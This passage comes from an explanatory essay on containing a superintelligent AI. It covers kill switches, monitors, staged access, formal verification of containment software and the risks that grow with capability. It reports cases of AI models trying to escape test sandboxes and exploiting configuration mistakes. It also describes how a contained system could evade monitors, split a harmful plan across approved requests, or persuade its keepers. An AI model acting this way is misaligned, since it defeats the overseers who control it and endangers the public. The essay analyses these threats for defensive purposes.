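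Two approvers also catch more honest mistakes, provided they work separately. If each independently misses one dangerous request in ten, both will miss about one in a hundred. But if both rely on the same summary written by the system, it may well mislead them both, and the second signature adds almost nothing. The rule slows everything down, and busy staff come to treat it as a formality. It also can't restrain an organisation whose leaders have agreed to misuse the system.

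Independent logging means a separate body keeps a record of every request, output and approval, on machines that neither the system nor its operators can edit. A log doesn't block anything, but it deters insiders and lets investigators reconstruct a failure, provided somebody reads it. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest of the company's incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It had the records all along, but it had watched only some high-risk tests in real time and had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

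Anthropic has since built an automatic monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks suspicious actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, this turns oversight into control. But with a superintelligence, the monitor would have to detect dangerous actions by something much cleverer than itself. A complete log might also run to millions of pages that no reviewer could follow.

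### Widening access in stages

Operators can't know in advance how well these measures will work together, so to keep early mistakes small, they would start with a few trusted users and a very narrow interface, and widen both only after a period without trouble. Anthropic did something similar with training environments already in use after its July disclosure. It paused the higher-risk ones for several weeks, then reopened most of them with a new monitor and kept some closed until people could review them by hand.

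A staged approach delays the benefits, which does harm if the system could be saving lives. It also needs a rule about when to test again, because a model can improve between stages. Anthropic's 2025 framework set intervals in time and in the amount of computing used for training, while the South Korean company Naver chose to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Most companies' frameworks have no regular schedule. The approach is weakest against a system that behaves well because its access is narrow, since its good behavior would then be little evidence of how it would act at the next stage.

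### Shutdown

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, considers it technically trivial to shut down a system in one place: "You literally unplug a cable." He called a worldwide shutdown "almost impossible" (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, September 2026).

Most commercial AI is closer to the worldwide case. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) describes systems that run in data centres around the world, each with backups for outages. Anyone trying to stop such a system would first have to find every place it runs. That may be harder than finding where it was trained, because running a model takes far less computing than training it, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*. The sites that could host a copy are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

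Cutting off a data centre's grid electricity may not shut it down. In July 2026, a power-line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, made them switch to emergency power. Load on the grid fell by more than 3 gigawatts almost at once, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026). The backup equipment would work equally well if a government cut the power to turn the machines off. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that some new data centres generate all their own power, and that the company Crusoe built a 300-megawatt gas plant to supplement the grid at its campus in Texas.

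Colgan and colleagues set out six steps that people could take against a system out of control, and each can fail:

1. The developer monitors the system, but the system hides what it is doing.
2. The developer or cloud provider cuts its connections and cancels its passwords, but it holds accounts that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model, but copies already run on other people's machines.
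4. The data centre's operator turns off the building, but only if somebody can reach the operator and the operator agrees.
5. Network companies block the traffic, but they miss a path.
6. The utility cuts the power, but the generators start.

They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough today. They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who may order a shutdown and neglecting how to carry it out. Several such proposals are before Congress, including a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act.

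A contained superintelligence could avoid many of these problems if it ran at a single site, with a switch that cut off both the grid and the generators. The operators would give up some computing power and have no backup site. The switch would help only while the weights stayed at that site, because it couldn't shut down a copy running elsewhere.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip could require a signal from the authorities every minute and stop if none came. The advantage is that an attacker who destroys the sender also stops the machine, but lost signals would cause false alarms. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, if one signal in a million went missing at random, chips would stop without good reason about 144 times a day. If each chip waited for three missed signals in a row, these stoppages would almost disappear, but a system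 that had got out of control could keep running for three minutes. The Indian Express adds that hackers could take over a shutdown mechanism, and that building one into chips could take years.

The greatest weakness may be reluctance to use the switch. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned", since a shutdown is costly and lets competitors get ahead. This reluctance would grow as the system became more useful. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that losing a widely used model could disrupt businesses overnight. A public-interest tool that hospitals relied on would be even harder to turn off, particularly if the warning were ambiguous. Operators could reduce the pressure to keep it running by requiring every essential service to maintain a working substitute, though this would be wasteful in normal times.

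### After a failure

Any of these measures may fail, so the operators also need an emergency plan. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what responders would need to find out, including where the incident started, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them. For a single contained system, the operators could work out most of this in advance and rehearse the plan.

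The most detailed plan comes from Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He separates accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which a system actively resists control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that operators can reset quickly, like the ones that halt stock trading in a crash. The breakers should disconnect the system by default if anyone tampers with them. Against a system that resists, he recommends escalating in steps, with each harsher step requiring higher authority and staying in force until people have verified that the threat is gone.

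Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much disruption they cause. Class 0 affects at most one data centre. Class 1 restricts networks or groups of data centres, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which could endanger billions of people who depend on it for food, water and medicine. A failure that left the superintelligence inside its building would require a Class 0 response. If it copied itself elsewhere, the failure could require a Class 1 or 2 response, so the measures that keep the weights in place do the most to limit the disruption from a failure.

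Even after the system was stopped, a hidden copy could start again once people restored the networks. Gruetzemacher thinks that only replacing the affected equipment would give nearly complete confidence that no copy remained. He also accepts that some losses of control would be impossible to reverse. He has no response plan for those, only measures to make them less likely, such as physical controls on energy infrastructure that no software can override.

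### One experiment through every layer

Suppose that researchers ask a contained superintelligence for a treatment for a drug-resistant infection, and it wants to test a compound on bacteria in a dish. Its request might go through these steps:

1. The system can't order chemicals or operate equipment, so it fills in a form, which is the only thing it may send out.
2. A simple program checks that the form names one of 1,000 approved compounds, one of 20 strains of bacteria, one of 10 doses and one of 5 durations. It deletes anything else.
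3. Two scientists who have no other contact with the system review the request separately, and both must approve it.
4. An outside body records the form and both decisions before any work begins.
5. A technician tests the compound on one sealed dish. The laboratory moves to a larger experiment only if the result is harmless and a second laboratory can repeat it.
6. Staff send the measurements back to the system as a short list of numbers.
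7. If an alarm goes off at any point, the operators cut the power, and the laboratory isolates every sample that came from the system's recent requests.

The weights stay in place throughout, and a scientist trying to make a weapon would need a colleague's help and would leave a record outside the organisation's reach. If someone made a careless mistake at one step, another step would usually catch it. But if someone accidentally connected the machine to the internet, the system could bypass steps two to six, which is why Anthropic's rule about checking the isolation every time matters so much.

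The form allows a million different experiments, so each request gives the system about as much choice as twenty yes-or-no answers. The system could spread a harmful plan over many requests. Each experiment might be harmless by itself, and both scientists might be right to approve it, while the series led the laboratory towards a substance whose danger nobody understood. Someone would have to study the requests together to notice this, and even then the pattern might make sense only to the system.

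These restrictions would also make the system less useful. The best treatment may use a compound that isn't on the list, and the program would delete that request without anyone seeing it. The operators could let the system propose new compounds, but that would widen the interface where its ideas are hardest to check. If each request took two days and depended on the previous result, the laboratory could run only about 180 experiments a year.

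### What developers have committed to

Several frontier developers have published frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of these frameworks for SaferAI. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, each scored from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). One researcher scored each area first, and two others reviewed all the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

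What Stelling and colleagues call "containment measures" is narrower than containment as defined here. It covers information security against theft of the model, including by the model itself. The scores vary more than for any other kind of safeguard they examined:

| Company | Overall score | Containment measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 18% | 74% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 40% |
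| OpenAI | 33% | 40% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |

Amazon did best because it described its security over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards. Stelling and colleagues separately scored how clearly each company said what its security must achieve, and the order was quite different. Meta, which had described few measures, got 75% for stating a goal. OpenAI had described measures but got 10% because it didn't say how much security would be enough. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored highest, with 90%, but SaferAI had helped write its framework.

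Evidence that the measures work was scarcer. No company scored above 50% for showing that its containment measures met its own goals, or above 25% for having outsiders verify this. Safeguards against loss of control, the assessment's closest equivalent to containing a system that resists, had a median score of 6%, and OpenAI scored highest with 30%. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors did, so a careless rival could lower their standards.

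These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with excellent security but a terse framework would score badly, while one that made detailed promises and broke them would score well. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good, and Anthropic has since replaced the version they assessed. The scores therefore can't show which company is safest, but they do show that in 2025 an outsider could learn rather little from a developer's official policy about how it would contain a dangerous model.

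Some of the gaps are in the science and not only in the paperwork, so even a well-intentioned developer could not yet close them all. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out research priorities drawn up with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of the leading AI companies. They stated that present methods for building trustworthy AI do not cover all the risks, and they were writing about general-purpose AI far weaker than a superintelligence. Their three main research areas were assessing risks, designing safer systems, and monitoring systems and intervening after deployment. They also wanted secure facilities where outsiders could test a model without being able to steal it.

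The incidents of summer 2026 led to changes faster than the frameworks had. OpenAI set out plans in late August to improve security around its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, and in September it paused work on the most capable ones. Besides its new monitor and rules for outside testers, Anthropic moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation in August and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. By September it had also added a pre-release test of whether a model stays within bounds when given a badly configured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

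Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various configuration mistakes, though none led to a compromise of anything outside.

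## Can mathematics prove that containment works, or that it cannot?

Audits and tests can find faults in a containment system, but they can't show that none remain. A mathematical proof could rule out faults in whatever it covered. In 2021 a group of computer scientists proved a theorem that seems to rule out such a proof for a superintelligence. In 2026 two researchers proved that a piece of software would hold an AI to a fixed policy however capable the AI was. Both theorems are sound. They seem to conflict because they differ on what containment has to achieve.

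### The halting problem

The 2021 theorem builds on a much older result about ordinary programs. Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers stops at once, while one that keeps adding 1 to a total never stops. It is often hard to tell which a program will do. For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. It will run forever if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory from 1742, is true, and stop if it is false. Running the program can't prove that it runs forever, because however long it has run, it may still stop later.

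The halting problem is to find one procedure that can take any program and any input and correctly determine, in a finite time, whether the program would stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. A common version of the argument starts with somebody claiming to have written a perfect predictor. A rival then writes a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what is predicted. If the prediction is that the program will stop, it loops forever, and if the prediction is that it will run forever, it stops. The predictor is wrong about this program either way, so it isn't perfect.

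Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no procedure gets every case right. A procedure could still get many cases right, and undecidability alone doesn't make any particular case unknowable.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied Turing's result to AI. They pictured a superintelligence as a machine with a program R, which receives the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. They called the machine containable if some control strategy would stop it from acting whenever there was reason to predict harm to humans, and let it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs two functions:

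- Harm(R, D) answers whether running R on D would harm humans. It has to work this out in isolation, since a check that caused the harm would be no use.
- Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm answers yes and allows it if Harm answers no.

To show that nobody can write a version of Harm that is always right, they constructed a third program, HaltHarm. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Nobody needs to know whether T stops.
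2. HaltHarm first runs T on I, sealed off from the world so that this part can't hurt anyone. It then runs HarmHumans, a short routine that definitely does harm.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T stops. So HaltHarm is harmful if T stops, and harmless if T runs forever.
4. Suppose that Harm is always right, and ask it about HaltHarm. If it answers yes, T stops. If it answers no, T runs forever.
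5. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So no such function exists.

For example, if T is the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, a perfect Harm function's safety check would also settle the conjecture.

So far the proof is about programs in general. Alfonseca and colleagues connected it to superintelligence by adding an assumption with two parts. First, they argued that a superintelligence and the world it deals with are so complex that its program must be able to simulate any other program on any input. Second, they assumed that the machine has at least one operation that harms humans. The machine might then run HaltHarm with any choice of T, and no single algorithm can judge all of these cases. The first part of the assumption is less extravagant than it sounds. An ordinary laptop can simulate any other program if it has enough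 memory, and Turing remarked that a person with paper, a pencil and a rubber can too.

They also drew on Rice's theorem of 1953, which generalises Turing's result. Under this theorem, if some programs have a certain property in what they compute and others lack it, no procedure can tell for every program whether it has that property. Alfonseca and colleagues count both "harms humans" and "displays superintelligence" as such properties, so they suggest that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived.

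Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes that Rice's theorem proves containment undecidable. The theorem applies only to what a program computes, and Fox argues that containment also depends on how the program computes it. For example, a program might write a secret into its working memory, where anyone watching could read it, then erase it and return a harmless answer. Another program might give the same answers without leaking anything. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable if it concerns outputs alone, and he suspects that it is undecidable on his own definition too. His objection barely weakens the main theorem, because the HaltHarm argument doesn't use Rice's theorem, but it shows that a containment boundary has to cover more than the official output.

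### What the theorem leaves possible

The public heard a stronger claim than the authors had proved. The Max Planck Society, which employed two of them, announced in the press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". Manuel Alfonseca had said something similar when an early version of the paper circulated in 2016, telling Motherboard that if such an AI were possible, it would not be feasible to make sure it never harmed humans (Pearson, 2016).

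The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge thought this kind of summary was wrong. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) pointed out that the theorem rules out a procedure for judging every program, whereas engineers want to judge particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement either, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have verified software as complicated as an operating system. CSER also rejected the added assumption, arguing that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs and that a system that ran them indiscriminately would hardly be superintelligent.

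CSER is right about what the theorem proves. Its advice is harder to apply to the AI of 2026, because developers don't write a trained model line by line as they would an operating system, and many AI agents routinely write and run new programs. CSER also conceded that the consequences of complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how quickly this difficulty grows with the busy beaver puzzle. The goal is to find which of the simplest possible computers, with a given number of internal states, writes the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, the best known five-state machine stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about forty others remained unresolved. The best known six-state machine ran for more than 10^36,534 steps. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof covering all of the nearly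 17 trillion possible machines. So even programs that are very hard to analyse can sometimes be understood, as CSER would expect. But it took decades to analyse machines that can be fully described on one line, whereas a frontier model consists of a vast number of weights.

Another way round the theorem is to let Control block some harmless programs by mistake. Alfonseca and colleagues require it to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one, and the contradiction depends on both requirements. The crudest such Control would block everything. A better one would search for a proof that the program is safe, and block the program if it found none within an hour. It would allow HaltHarm only after proving that T never stops. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, worried in the Max Planck Society release that an observer couldn't tell whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat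 or had stopped to contain it. With a deadline this doesn't matter, because the program stays blocked in both cases.

A checker like this never approves a harmful program, as long as its definition of harm is right, but it also fails to approve some safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which reuses the HaltHarm construction, states this limit in its title. Nobody can say in general how many useful programs would go unapproved. The theorem allows a checker that approves nine useful programs in ten, which would be a great success, but it also allows one that approves only trivial programs, which would be a waste of effort.

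### Building something that can be checked

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues take CSER's advice further by proposing to build AI only from parts proven safe, joined by operations that preserve safety. They want every such system to stop after a fixed amount of computing. A standard neural network already does this, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If the input also has a fixed size, a checker could in principle try every possible input and look at every output.

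In practice it couldn't, because an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10^301 possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the network unverified and filtering its output. A separate program, the judge, checks each answer and replaces any it rejects with a harmless standard one. This guarantees that every answer satisfies the judge, whatever the network does. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is then writing a judge that captures what people want.

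The halting problem returns when a network's output becomes its next input, as it does in an agent. The loop might never stop even though each step does, and a judge designed for single answers doesn't assess the combined effect of a hundred. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

A time limit has to apply to the real run as well as the safety check. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that a time-limited check misses dangerous programs that are too slow for it. For example, if a checker simulates a program for a million steps, a dangerous program modified to idle for the first million will look safe. But if the operators also stop the real run after a million steps, the modified program is cut off before it can do harm.

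Alfonseca and colleagues had already answered this kind of proposal in the original paper. They knew that engineers verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but thought the approach useless for a superintelligence. They argued that a system able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, and that such a system can't be verified.

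This objection is serious for verifying the superintelligence itself, but much weaker against restricting what leaves the machine. A system could use any method to look for a drug against an epidemic and still have to return its answer as one short description of a molecule. The objection matters more for tasks where the system has to act continually and in ways nobody listed beforehand, such as coordinating hospitals during an outbreak.

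Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that people tackle other undecidable problems with approximate methods, so the best case for containment would be an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". As the over-cautious checker shows, all of those errors could be needless refusals. If some are dangerous approvals, a low average error rate may offer little protection. A checker that fails on one program in a billion could fail every time on programs that a superintelligence had designed to defeat it. Computability theory can't determine how much remaining risk people should tolerate.

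### When the system rewrites itself

The most pessimistic recent argument, in Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), is that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time, because staying safe after the change is itself a property of what a program computes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker could in principle verify one fixed system on one finite machine, though the computation needed might be hopelessly large.

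Operators could instead check each new version after the change, but they would have to halt the system during the check or let it act unchecked. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate, and he doesn't count such a system as general. He also proves that for any finite set of tests, there is a system that passes them all and misbehaves on some other input. He thinks a second AI supervising the first wouldn't help, because a supervisor capable of the job would be just as hard to verify.

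He objects to Melo and colleagues on related grounds. A proof about one finite machine doesn't carry over to the other finite machines the system might turn itself into, and no algorithm can decide safety across all of them. That is correct, but the operators of a contained system need a guarantee only for the machine in their building, and they can forbid changes to it or require a new check after each change.

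The container doesn't have to change when the system inside it does. If a program allows only three kinds of message out of the building, it can keep doing so however often the superintelligence rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita's results count against certifying a self-improving superintelligence, but much less against certifying its container, provided the system can't modify that too. He regards boxing as a sacrifice of the system's reach rather than a solution, which is fair.

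### Proving the container instead of the AI

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) leaves the AI unverified and proves properties of the software around it. Most AI agents act through such software. The model issues a request to open a file or use a tool, and an ordinary program carries it out. Because people wrote that program, they can analyse it with the usual methods of software verification.

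The AI's requests must come from a fixed list of types, such as "read this file", with the details filled in. The proof covers every request on the list, with any details and in any order, so it needs no assumption about what the AI knows, wants or plans. Moon and Varshney compare this to a nuclear reactor whose control rods drop by gravity when the active controls fail. A more intelligent AI might choose its requests better, but the proof would still cover them because they would come from the same list.

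Their theorem compares two descriptions of the containment software. The simple description sets out which effects may occur. The detailed one sets out how the software handles each request. In plain words, the theorem has two assumptions:

1. Under the simple description, no sequence of requests ever produces an effect that the policy forbids.
2. The two descriptions start in matching states, and every step of the detailed one matches a step of the simple one. If the simple step obeys the policy, so does the detailed step.

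Therefore, no run of the detailed description produces a forbidden effect, whatever the AI asks for. The first step of any run matches a step of the simple description and leaves the two in matching states, so the second step also has a match, and so on. The entire run thus matches a run of the simple description, and all of those are safe by the first assumption.

To apply this to a real computer, Moon and Varshney need a third assumption, which they call effect exclusivity. Everything the AI can do to the outside world must pass through the interface that the proof describes. Nobody proves this assumption, so the operators have to make it true by how they build and run the machine.

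### A test on a small program

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework for building AI agents. They gave it an interface with four types of action and a policy with three rules. The agent may read files only in one folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

Writing such proofs by hand is slow, so Claude models wrote the descriptions and the proofs. A checker for Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, then accepted or rejected the result. As with a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, nobody had to trust the AI that wrote the proof. But a checker can't verify that the policy is the one people wanted, and an AI that writes both the policy and the proof might choose a policy that is easy to satisfy.

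They took two precautions against this. First, they kept the model that wrote the safety rules from seeing the software, so it couldn't simply describe what the software already did and call that safe. Second, they required three checks before the final verification. The files had to be valid Dafny, a version of the proof with its substance removed had to fail, and a version with a plausible mistake added had to fail too. If either altered version had passed, the original would have proved very little.

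Moon and Varshney tested two workflows, one for an agent that reads files and one for an agent that looks up documents to answer questions. They ran each with and without the information barrier, and every part of all four runs passed the three checks and the final verification. Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Moon and Varshney also translated the verified software into Python, an ordinary programming language, and sent it a mix of permitted and forbidden requests. The Python version recorded only permitted effects.

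The test shows that the method works on a small scale. It didn't use a very capable AI, but the proof covers every request such an AI could send. The method remains untested on interfaces with dozens of action types, which Moon and Varshney name as the next step. The assumptions also remain untested on a real machine with a superintelligence inside it.

### Effects outside the proof

The theorem doesn't cover faults below the interface, such as bugs in Python or the operating system, hardware failures, or information that leaks through the timing of operations. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the Linux operating system, disclosed in April 2026, that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade and could give an intruder full control of a machine. They recommend putting the verified software inside a conventional sandbox to limit the damage from such flaws. Engineers can also verify some of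 the lower layers, as they have with seL4, a small operating system core, but that proof still assumes that the hardware works correctly.

Simple mistakes can also break effect exclusivity. If verified containment software had been running in the tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its proof would have remained valid, but the models could still have bypassed the software through the open internet connection.

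A proof's value also depends on how narrow the interface is. If the AI is allowed to "run any command", as many useful agents are today, the proof can guarantee little more than that the AI ran commands. Moon and Varshney sensibly conclude that safety would depend on designers choosing narrow interfaces, and add that outsiders could inspect and criticise that choice more easily than a model's training.

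### Policies that prove too little

The PocketFlow test also revealed a subtler problem with the template that Moon and Varshney had supplied for the safety rules. The template had places to record which files the agent read and which tools it used, but the second workflow read no files and used no tools. Its sensitive action was reading documents from an approved list, and the template had no place to record documents.

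With the information barrier in place, the model recorded each document as a tool. The labels were odd, but the rule "every tool used is on the approved list" still required every document to be on that list. Without the barrier, the model had information showing that documents weren't tools, so it left the record of tools empty. The rule was then trivially true, and the proof didn't restrict which documents the agent could read. This version still passed all three checks and the final verification.

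Moon and Varshney discovered this by comparing the two versions, and they propose also checking that each safety rule applies to something that can actually happen. That check would catch this mistake, but the halting problem prevents it from working in every case. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that if a policy language is expressive enough, no program can decide, for every policy written in it, whether the policy ever forbids anything. It also describes a more limited language in which a program can decide this. A careful designer would therefore want a simple policy language as well as a narrow interface for the AI.

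Even a policy that forbids many things may omit a serious danger. Suppose the rules for a sealed laboratory ban every chemical known to be dangerous. Even if the software were proved to enforce the list perfectly, the system could request two harmless chemicals that form an unknown poison when mixed. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the laboratory was safe. Similarly, a proof in Lean can be correct but prove the wrong thing if the statement is badly worded. The Riemann Hypothesis has a vetted statement, but nobody has a comparable one for everything a superintelligence mustn't do.

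### Harm in what the policy allows

Moon and Varshney's method can check a message's destination, length and form, but not whether the message is true or would manipulate its reader. They deliberately exclude such properties because judging them means interpreting what the AI wrote. This is a large exclusion, since a superintelligence might be very persuasive.

A much older result explains part of the difficulty. In computer security, a "reference monitor" is a program that checks every relevant action and blocks any that would break the rules. According to *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that such monitors can enforce only rules whose violations each show up at some definite point during the run. "Never contact an address that isn't on the list" is such a rule, because the monitor can stop the first forbidden message. But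 a monitor at the boundary can't enforce "Never give advice that leads to a famine", because the famine would happen elsewhere and much later, and the message could look harmless when it leaves.

### Why both theorems can be true

HaltHarm shows how the two theorems are compatible. Suppose that a superintelligence runs HaltHarm inside verified containment software. Nobody can say in advance whether T will stop, or therefore whether the system will ever try to harm anyone. If T runs forever, nothing happens. If T stops, the system requests to run HarmHumans, and the software blocks the request because HarmHumans isn't on the list of permitted actions. The operators are safe in both cases without having to predict which will occur.

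Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can foresee all the consequences of every program. Moon and Varshney don't need to foresee them, because they restrict which effects can cross the boundary and leave the program unrestricted inside it. The two results are compatible if the boundary is good, because the 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues assumes in part that the machine has an operation that harms humans, and a good boundary removes that operation.

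This works only if nothing on the permitted list can do the same harm by another route. Somebody has to judge that from what is known about chemistry, biology and human behaviour, and these fields may lack definitions precise enough to support a proof. The judgement is much easier for some interfaces than for others. If a sealed system's proofs can only be accepted or rejected, people can think through the possible consequences of each verdict. If the system is allowed to write policy advice, the permitted outputs include every argument that fits on the page, which is too many for anyone to review in advance.

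## Does containment get weaker as the system gets more capable?

Moon and Varshney's proof holds however capable the AI is, but it covers only the software at the boundary. It leaves out the hardware, the staff and the choice of permitted actions, and critics of containment expect all of these to become less reliable as the system improves. They argue that a more capable system would find more flaws in its container, act faster than its keepers could respond and be better at persuading them. It would also be more useful, so people would give it more access.

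If the critics are right, a container that has held every AI so far may still fail with the next one. But the four premises are separate, and a designer may be able to avoid some of the problems.

### Acting faster

The oldest argument that containment weakens as systems become more capable is based on speed. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed constraining superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine and safely use their results. In reply, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asked readers to imagine being confined to their own house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, given some years of their own time, the readers could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

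At that ratio, one day for the keepers is a million days for the system, or about 2,700 years. If the keepers hold a ten-minute meeting about a suspicious answer, the system has 19 years to prepare for their next question. It could do five years of plotting in less than three minutes of their time.

Vinge called this "weak superhumanity", because the prisoner has an ordinary mind that runs fast. He thought a stronger kind would differ from people as people differ from dogs, and he doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. He therefore assumed a prisoner less capable than a superintelligence would probably be.

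A million was only an illustration. Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion*, a more recent essay on why people could not control a superintelligence, uses a much smaller ratio. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of a rapidly expanding company. During the executive's eight-hour day, each employee would do 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary weeks. The executive could perhaps still set a general direction, but would learn about most decisions long after the company had acted on them.

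This analogy fits an AI that runs a business better than one in a sealed building. The company keeps acting while its boss thinks, whereas a contained system has to wait. If the operators accept one answer a day, a system that thinks a million times faster than they do has the equivalent of about 2,700 years to compose each answer. The extra time makes the answer better, or more dangerous, but the system still sends only one. Vinge's prisoners also needed somebody to follow their advice. So for a contained system, speed is mostly a threat because it gives the system longer to look for flaws or work out how to persuade someone.

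The operators can also pause the system between questions or limit the computing it may use on each one, and a paused system can't plan. The masters in Vinge's story have no such power over their prisoners. Pausing causes little disruption if the system's job is to prove theorems, but it isn't possible if the job is to run a power grid.

Another common reply is that intelligence does not remove physical limits. Bacteria in a dish take hours to grow however fast the system thinks, and 2,700 years of thought can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) mentions experiments, hardware production, access to data and computing budgets as bottlenecks that could slow even AI that helps to develop better AI. These limits help containment because a sealed system can't freely rehearse a plan that depends on the outside world. The plan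 has to work the first time, or failed attempts may reveal it.

Vinge pointed out that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out possibilities in their heads, and he expected faster machines to extend that advantage. A good enough simulation can replace some experiments, especially in mathematics and software, where the system may have everything it needs. Simulation would be much less reliable for predicting how a particular guard will react on a given night.

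Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, is less reassured by a system's lack of outside experience. According to the summary of his interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. That is plausible for a system that has learned about the world from an enormous amount of text. It is a reason to doubt that inexperience would keep a system harmless, but not to think that the system could act through a channel it doesn't have.

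Physical limits can also be looser than they seem. The 10-kilobyte-a-second link would take three years to transmit a one-terabyte model. Greater intelligence can't speed up the link, but it might reduce how much has to go through it. If a superintelligence could write a one-gigabyte program that was nearly as dangerous as itself, sending that program would take only about 28 hours. The operators can calculate the link's capacity much more reliably than they can estimate how small a dangerous message could be.

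### Finding more flaws

There is more evidence about flaws than about speed, because several groups now measure how well AI breaks into computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the security tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

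Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI considers it unclear whether they mark the start of a new, faster trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the February estimate counts tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). A system that planned in secret for months might not face such a limit.

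A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, conducted with ten professional security experts, reached a similar conclusion. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models Lyptus tested succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert about three hours. Both groups measure ability by the length of tasks, so they may share some errors, but they are unlikely to both be wrong about the direction of the trend.

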